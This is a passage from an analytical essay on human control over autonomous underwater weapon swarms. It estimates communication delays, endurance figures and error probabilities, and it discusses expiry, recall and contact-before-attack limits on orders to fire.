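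Changing the search area is less urgent, but all the vehicles must switch to the same new area. Its corners fit into one short message. If eighteen vehicles receive the message and two do not, those two will keep searching waters the officer wanted them to leave, perhaps because a friendly submarine was about to pass through. The officer could schedule the change several minutes ahead and use that time to find out which vehicles have not replied.

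Yan and Guan come close to admitting that existing methods of human control do not suit these conditions. They write that a fully autonomous swarm cannot work efficiently and reliably in complex seas and on certain important occasions, and that engineers should then add human intelligence to the system. Their example is a remotely operated robot that grips an object while its operator watches, feels the force on the arm and continually corrects the robot. They concede that this method cannot transfer directly to a mixed swarm because communication at sea is weak. However, their example concerns skill in carrying out a task, and giving permission to fire takes far fewer messages.

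### What relays and prediction give back

The most effective remedy is to shorten the distance the message travels under water. Suppose four unmanned boats each stay within 2 kilometres of five submerged vehicles, and each group uses its own frequencies. Sound then takes only 1.3 seconds to reach a boat, and a full round of reports takes about 9 seconds instead of 210. At Teledyne's fastest rate, an image reaches the boat in about 27 seconds, and radio or a satellite carries it onward in roughly one more second. An officer ashore could judge an image and send back an answer in about a minute, which makes it practical again for a person to look at evidence before an attack.

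A relay boat also has drawbacks, which Yan and Guan identify in buoys. A relay on the surface is exposed, and each extra step adds delay. An enemy who finds the boats knows roughly where the submerged vehicles are, and one who jams a boat's radio cuts off all five vehicles below it. A navy might accept these risks near its own coast, where it could use fixed buoys. *Research progress and prospects of underwater target detection based on buoys* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes buoys as platforms that can watch important places around the clock and send information in real time. Far from home, a relay could reveal vehicles that rely mainly on staying undetected.

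The vehicles could instead relay messages from one to another up to the surface. Yang and colleagues describe the trade-offs between routing methods. In one method, vehicles pass each message towards shallower water and need to know only their own depth. This is simple, but the vehicles nearest the surface may drain their batteries forwarding the others' messages, and the method performs poorly when vehicles are far apart. In another, messages spread through many neighbours at once, which shortens the delay but uses a lot of energy. Several of these methods perform badly in sparse networks, such as a swarm spread out to search a large area.

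Mixed groups combine the relays with other sensors. Yu and colleagues list a 2016 American demonstration in which a submarine launched an underwater vehicle, which released two smaller ones. A small drone launched from a float then relayed messages between those two and the submarine. They also list a Chinese project, begun in February 2023 by the laboratory that owns the Zhu Hai Yun, to connect aerial, surface and underwater craft around a mothership for ocean observation. A drone can also give the officer an independent view, which a better link to a submerged vehicle cannot. If the vehicle detects a surface ship by sound and classifies it as hostile, the drone can photograph the ship, and no picture has to pass through the water. This does not help with submerged targets. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Underwater Cooperative Target Tracking Using Maritime Cross-Domain Swarms*, see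 great potential in mixed groups for tracking such targets, but describe the coordination between air, surface and underwater craft as imperfect.

Yan and Guan point out another fault that designers could correct. Most route-planning software ignores link quality, so a vehicle may lose contact when it improves its course. They describe newer methods in which a vehicle measures the signal-to-noise ratio as it travels and uses it to choose a route. This could mean that a vehicle about to attack first moves to where it can receive an officer's answer, though it might lose time or a good firing position.

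Sending less data is cheaper than adding boats. Yan and Guan describe methods in which vehicles process data on board and share results instead of raw recordings. This frees the channel for more reports but has the same weakness as a text report. Sending a small piece of the image would be a better compromise. A sonar cutout of 64 by 64 pixels, at one byte per pixel and without compression, takes about 16 seconds to send at 2 kilobits a second. The officer might be able to tell a long hull from a rock, though probably not one navy's submarine from another's.

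Control engineers also try to cancel out delay by prediction. If a report is τ seconds old, software can estimate the present position as

x(t) ≈ x(t − τ) + vτ

where v is the last known velocity. This works well for the swarm's own vehicles, since the software knows their plans, and it can keep a formation together between messages. A target may turn. After 51 seconds, a submarine that can do 10 knots could be anywhere within about 260 metres of its last reported position, and after 250 seconds within about 1.3 kilometres. Prediction gives the officer a more useful chart, provided that it marks estimated positions as estimates and shows how large the uncertainty has become. It adds nothing to the evidence on what the target is.

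### A trial that would measure it

All these times are calculated from published rates, and a working swarm could be slower or faster. *Exploration of Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Underwater Acoustic Network Routing*, a Chinese paper, reviews software that learns which path a message should take. It reports shorter delays and lower energy use, but notes that the research still relies mainly on simulation and calls for trials at sea. Published accounts of the record test, with 116 vehicles in a pool, mention no messages between the vehicles, so they cannot show how long messages take in practice.

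The published results of a useful sea trial would include how long messages took, what share never arrived, and how long an operator needed to stop the group. The stopping time should run from the moment something goes wrong, for example when a vehicle begins to follow a harmless ship that the organisers have sent into the area, until the last vehicle has obeyed. It would then include the time the operator took to notice the problem. The organisers should repeat the test with and without surface relays, in shallow water with ships passing, and at moments the operator cannot predict.

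The results should include the slowest stops and every vehicle that failed to respond, because the average could look good even if one vehicle kept going. They would also need to cover many attempts. If 60 independent stop orders all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1 percent would take about 300 successes in a row.

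## How long an order to attack stays valid

An order that reaches a vehicle promptly can still be out of date when the vehicle acts on it. Suppose that on 1 June an officer tells a submerged vehicle to attack any enemy submarine it finds in a certain strait that month. On 9 June the enemy's submarines leave, and a neutral navy sends one of its own through. On 15 June the governments agree to a ceasefire. By 20 June marine growth covers part of the vehicle's sonar, and the vehicle confuses vessels it could tell apart on 1 June. Any of these changes could make a torpedo fired on 21 June a mistake, even though the officer's decision was sound when it was made.

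The officer gave an advance authorization, which is permission to attack that the vehicle may use later without further contact. The four views of the human role rely on such permission to different degrees. Officers on a nearby crewed ship can renew an order daily. A vehicle that decides alone may carry an order for weeks, and that order is then the only human decision behind the attack. Anyone who holds that a person must keep the decision to fire has to settle whether a decision made three weeks earlier counts.

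### How long the vehicles stay out

Yunzhou Tech's Blue Whale is an 11-metre craft that runs fast on the surface and can dive and hang still in the water. CGTN (2025) reported its launch in Zhuhai on 28 April 2025 and the company's claim that it can remain submerged "in static suspension for over a month". A notice from the oceanographic institute that leads the project gives about 30 days (Fang, 2025, *The latest achievement of the National Natural Science Foundation of China’s major*). Cheung and Au repeat "over a month" but place the launch in September.

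The developers' own journal paper apparently gives a much shorter time of up to 72 hours submerged on standby, according to Ocean News' *New Unmanned Submersible Developed to Collect Typhoon Data and Improve Forecasting*, which summarises the paper. The craft can travel under water at 3 knots for about four hours, or about 12 nautical miles. Its top surface speed is also lower, at 23 knots instead of the 36 that CGTN reported. The launch-day figures may have been design goals, since the craft had not yet begun sea trials. Until someone publishes a trial of the longer stay, 72 hours is the safer figure. The Blue Whale carries instruments and research rockets for studying typhoons, so it is evidence about endurance, not weapons.

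China Daily's *Unmanned vessel sets milestone* (2026) reports a much longer surface journey by a 100-tonne unmanned vessel, a round trip of 4,206 kilometres between Zhoushan, south of Shanghai, and Sanya, on Hainan island. The trip took 248 hours, a little over ten days, at an average of about 9 knots, through fog, high seas and busy traffic. The vessel steered itself 96.57 percent of the time, and the newspaper does not explain who steered for the other eight and a half hours or so, or why. The developer, Beikun Intelligence, says the vessel can start to avoid other ships when they come within 3.7 kilometres and always stays at least 0.55 kilometres away from them.

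This is good evidence that software can navigate for ten days, but an attack order can go out of date in a way that navigation rules do not. "Keep clear of other ships" is as sensible on the tenth day as on the first, in peace or war. Whether a ship is still an enemy can depend on a government decision that the vessel's radar cannot detect.

Underwater gliders can work for months and cover thousands of kilometres, though at only about 1 knot, according to a 2026 review by Yan and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University. They add that two Chinese series, Sea Wing and Haiyan, keep setting endurance records. Wong (2019), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran its Sea Whale 2000 vehicle in the South China Sea for 37 days. Figures for larger vehicles come from exhibitions and estimates. NSPC Batten's *Sullivan White Paper* (2026) gives the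 range of the UUV-300CB, an 11.5-metre vehicle that China exhibited in Malaysia in 2024. Naval News estimates the range of the largest Chinese types, and Yan and colleagues give figures for the American Orca. The last column of the table is range divided by speed.

| Vehicle | Range (nautical miles) | Speed (knots) | Basis | Time under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUV-300CB | 450 | 5 | Exhibited model | Under 4 days |
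| Sea Whale 2000 | 1,086 | 1.2 on average | Trial | 37 days |
| Orca (US) | 6,500 | 3 | Published specification | 90 days |
| Largest Chinese types | About 10,000 | 5 (assumed) | Outside estimate | 83 days |

The Chinese ranges differ by a factor of more than twenty, so knowing only that a vehicle is "extra-large" is little help in estimating how long an order would have to last. The highest figure is the least reliable, because Naval News bases it mainly on the specifications of a concept that a Chinese shipbuilder displayed at a defence show. Real vehicles of about the right size do exist. Sutton, in *Chinese XLUUVs*, reports at least two 45-metre prototypes or designs in trials in the South China Sea, and he expects China to arm its extra-large vehicles. TWZ's *Giant Uncrewed Submarine Put Forward By Chinese Shipbuilder* describes a state shipbuilder's concept, possibly the one behind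 the range estimate, whose missions would include minelaying and attacks on ships.

A long-range vehicle need not be out of contact for its whole mission. According to Naval News, the largest types are probably diesel-electric, so they would have to come up for air to recharge their batteries and could receive messages at the same time. If a vehicle recharged every few days, an 83-day mission would include many chances to renew or cancel an order. A navy could still choose not to use them, because a vehicle is easier to find when its mast is above the water.

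### Waiting on the seabed

A vehicle that lies still uses no energy for propulsion, so it could outlast all of these. The South China Morning Post's article on the 2010 torpedo trial mentions a variant that an operator could plant on the seabed and activate in a clash or war. It also reports that Liang Guolong, the Harbin professor behind the trial, thinks a new generation of power supply would let such vehicles hide for long periods and ambush enemies. The article gives no duration and reports no test of either idea. Yan and colleagues similarly consider the Orca best suited to hidden deployment in advance, because it is slow and communicates poorly under water.

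The age of the human decision depends on what "activate" means. If the weapons stay locked until a coded message arrives, a person decides during the crisis, with current information, and the vehicle only has to receive the message. If the vehicle activates itself on a preset date, or after detecting explosions, the decision dates from the day its owner laid it, which could be months earlier. Explosions are also a poor sign of war in waters where people survey for oil or clear old mines. The newspaper does not specify which method the designers intended.

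A navy may be unable to turn the vehicle off again. It can place a transmitter near a vehicle that stays where it is, but after activation the vehicle may move out of range. If a crisis ended after two days, a vehicle that could no longer receive an order to stop would be dangerous because it could still attack.

Chinese researchers have tested underwater docking, which could help keep a waiting vehicle's orders current. IDSSE's *Underwater Vehicles* (2024), a page from a deep-sea institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a research vehicle called Stingray II that docked under water 27 times in 18 days, or once every 16 hours on average. It received power and exchanged signals without plugging in. A docking station with a cable to shore could give a vehicle new orders whenever it recharged, without it having to surface. The institute developed the method for long-term observation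 of the seabed. For military use, it would be more practical near China's coast than in a strait that an enemy watches.

### What months at sea do to the vehicle

An authorization also assumes that the vehicle still works as it did when the officer gave it. Yan and colleagues write that a fast vehicle meant to work alone for months needs an average of tens of thousands of hours between failures, perhaps even 100,000. If failures occur at random, the chance of completing a mission of t hours without one is

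P = e^(−t/M)

where M is the average time between failures. With M at 20,000 hours, a vehicle has about a 96 percent chance of getting through 30 days and a 90 percent chance of getting through 90. Twenty such vehicles have only about an even chance of all getting through 30 days. At 100,000 hours, the chance for all twenty rises to about 87 percent.

It is hard to check that a vehicle meets such a standard. Yan and colleagues point out that full-length tests would take too much time and money, and that accelerated tests and simulations cannot fully replace tests at sea. They recommend building vehicles that tolerate faults and reorganise themselves to work around them, instead of trying to guarantee that nothing breaks.

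This is sensible engineering, but it complicates the officer's decision. Suppose a vehicle leaves with two sonar arrays, loses one and carries on with the other. The officer approved attacks by a vehicle that could compare two arrays, but by the time it fires, it no longer can. Yan and colleagues include drifting sensors among the faults that could ruin a mission. For an armed vehicle, a drifting sensor may be worse than one that stops working, because the software may keep using its readings. Designers could make permission to attack lapse when the vehicle fails a self-test, although a self-test can also miss a slow drift.

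The vehicle's estimate of its position also becomes less accurate over time. In ten days at 5 knots, a vehicle covers 1,200 nautical miles. An error of 1 percent of that distance is 12 nautical miles, enough to put it in the wrong country's waters. Yan and colleagues warn that correcting the built-up error can make the vehicle easier to detect. According to the review, Norway's HUGIN Endurance has an error of no more than 0.01 percent, or about 220 metres over the same distance. But it also corrects its position using the shape of the seabed and fixed beacons, and an enemy's strait may have no beacons.

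Yan and colleagues want vehicles to analyse what they find and reorder their tasks as conditions change. They concede that in a complex underwater contest, learning software may make decisions that people find hard to explain. They also write that software trained on recorded data has trouble adjusting to a new environment once it is aboard. Both weaknesses matter more on a long mission, because the sea in the sixth week may differ from anything in the training data and no one is there to notice odd behaviour.

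The review still assigns command to people. It forecasts groups in which unmanned craft do the dangerous work and crewed ones keep command and control, which it sums up as 体系有人、装备无人, roughly "people in the system, none in the equipment". Yan and colleagues do not explain how a crewed ship would command a vehicle it cannot reach for days. They also use 人不在回路, "person not in the loop", but to describe power supplies that run unattended. Their comments on attack concern Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater weapon. They note worldwide concern about the safety and ethics of its ability to attack automatically, and call for better control and clear responsibility.

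### A recall between contacts

Two calculations show how much a long authorization can cost. Their numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real vehicle.

If a vehicle makes contact every 12 hours and its headquarters decides to recall it at a random moment between contacts, the recall waits 6 hours on average and 12 at most, however fast the message travels. If one contact in five fails, the average wait grows to 9 hours. At 5 knots, the vehicle can cover 60 nautical miles between contacts, so it may also be far from where its officer last located it.

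During that wait, a vehicle can identify its target correctly and still attack wrongly. Suppose a ceasefire has begun, and the vehicle comes across an enemy warship once every ten days on average. The chance that it meets one before the recall arrives is about 2.5 percent. For twenty such vehicles, the chance that at least one attacks after the ceasefire is nearly 40 percent. Better recognition software would not reduce this risk, because the ships are the ones specified in the order.

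A swarm could take more or less time to recall than a single vehicle, depending on whether its members can relay the message. If the twenty vehicles make contact at random times and do not communicate with one another, the first receives the recall after 34 minutes on average and the last after about 11.4 hours. If the first vehicle could relay the recall by sound, the whole swarm might stop within an hour or so, provided that vehicle was close enough to the others and allowed to make noise. A designer who wants a dependable recall therefore has a reason to spread out the contact times and to make a recall the one message that vehicles always break silence to relay.

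### Forty judgments a day

In the other calculation, the political situation never changes but the mission gives the software many chances to be wrong. A vehicle judges 40 contacts a day for 30 days, and wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 as hostile. That is 1,200 judgments and an average of 1.2 such errors. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is a twentieth of the 2 percent in the earlier submarine hunt example. At least if every contact marked hostile leads to an attack, that rate is plainly unsafe over a month of judgments, even though it sounds safe for one.

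The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that their rate stays constant, but neither is likely. If the same ferry passes every day, the software may judge it correctly every time or wrongly every time. Such clustering lowers the chance of any error on a given mission, but passengers on a misjudged ferry are in danger every day. Ageing sensors, by contrast, make errors more likely. If the error rate doubled every ten days, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 and then 4 in 1,000, the average number of errors per mission would rise to 2.8 and the chance of at least one to 94 percent.

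Sending more vehicles makes this worse unless they check one another. Three vehicles that each judge 1,200 different contacts make 3.6 errors on average. If all three instead judge the same 1,200 contacts and take the two-out-of-three vote described earlier, the result depends on how many of their errors they share. Let p be each vehicle's error rate and c the share of errors that all three make together. The group is then wrong with a probability of roughly

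cp + 3(1 − c)²p²

| Share of errors in common | Average errors in 30 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| One tenth | 0.12 | 12% |
| Half | 0.6 | 45% |
| All | 1.2 | 70% |

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit, and three vehicles using the same classifier and poor data may be close to the bottom row.

The number of vehicles can also overstate the number of judgments. Yan and colleagues describe an American project in which dozens of small underwater vehicles form an array and share their data. They note that such groups can depend on expensive, powerful central nodes. If a central node does the classifying, the whole array produces only one judgment, and a vote among its members would be meaningless. Voting also can't correct an outdated order, because three vehicles that have all missed news of the ceasefire will agree with one another.

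### Limits that an order could carry

An officer who cannot stay in contact with a vehicle can still restrict its orders in advance. The simplest restriction is an expiry time, after which the vehicle may watch and report but not attack. The vehicle needs only a clock to apply this limit, and does not need a communication link, sonar or knowledge of its position. Underwater clocks drift enough to disturb communication, but an error of a minute hardly matters for an order that lasts a week. A similar time limit appears in the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, which bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control.

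In the example of forty judgments a day, an order that expired after seven days would cut the chance of a wrong attack from 70 to 24 percent. That gain nearly disappears if the officer renews the order every week without checking anything, because four weekly orders expose almost as many ships to the software as one monthly order. Renewal protects against attacks during a ceasefire that the officer knows about, but recognition errors fall only if the vehicle is armed for less time, meets fewer ships or has someone check its contacts.

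Fewer ships pass through a smaller area. If four vessels a day pass through instead of forty, the chance of at least one error in 30 days drops to about 11 percent. Limiting targets to a narrow class, such as submerged submarines, can protect ferries and fishing boats, as long as the software can tell a surface ship from a submarine.

Requiring contact before an attack gives the strongest protection. In the strict version, a person makes a fresh decision about the target, which turns the advance authorization into approval of a single shot. In a looser version, permission lasts for two hours after each contact. A vehicle with contacts every 12 hours would then be allowed to attack for a sixth of the time, and could never act on an order more than two hours old. In the other ten hours, it would lose some targets or have to surface to get permission. If contacts stopped altogether, the vehicle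 would withdraw by default. It could hold its fire after one missed contact and leave after several, so that a single radio failure would not make every vehicle leave the strait. Navies also have a financial reason to want vehicles back, since Yan and colleagues put the cost of a highly reliable one at ten million to a hundred million, presumably in yuan.

| Limit | What can defeat it | Nearest point in Chinese writing |
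|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Automatic renewal | The CICC engineering standard puts times into plans, but not as an end to permission to attack |
| Area | Navigation errors | The same standard puts positions into plans, but sets no boundary for attacks |
| Target class | Poor recognition | The same standard ranks targets, which does not rule any out |
| Contact before attack | Silence, jamming, or an "order" from another machine | The Submarine Academy's torpedo paper describes vehicles that surface for orders and attack on command |
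| Default to withdrawal | An enemy who blocks contact on purpose | The CICC standard has a vehicle that loses its network continue its preset task |

Contact before attack is the only one of the five limits that these Chinese writers clearly discuss, and those at the Submarine Academy do not require it for every mission. Yan and colleagues propose no expiry time, permitted area or recall rule for attacks, even though their review covers vehicles that would stay at sea for months. This omission is weak evidence about Chinese practice, because such limits belong in rules of engagement, legal manuals and staff papers and are unlikely to appear in a review of hulls, batteries and software.

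The engineering standard's rule for a lost network is more troubling. It has the vehicle continue its preset task, which is usually right for a survey or a patrol. But if the task includes an attack, the vehicle also continues with that when nobody can correct it. An engineer could fix this by making permission to attack a separate item that lapses while the rest of the task continues.

China's 2022 proposal at the United Nations comes closest to an official position on recall. It would ban "unacceptable" weapons, one feature of which is that no one can stop them once they have started. A vehicle that makes contact every 12 hours only partly fits that description, because its owner can stop it twice a day but not in between.
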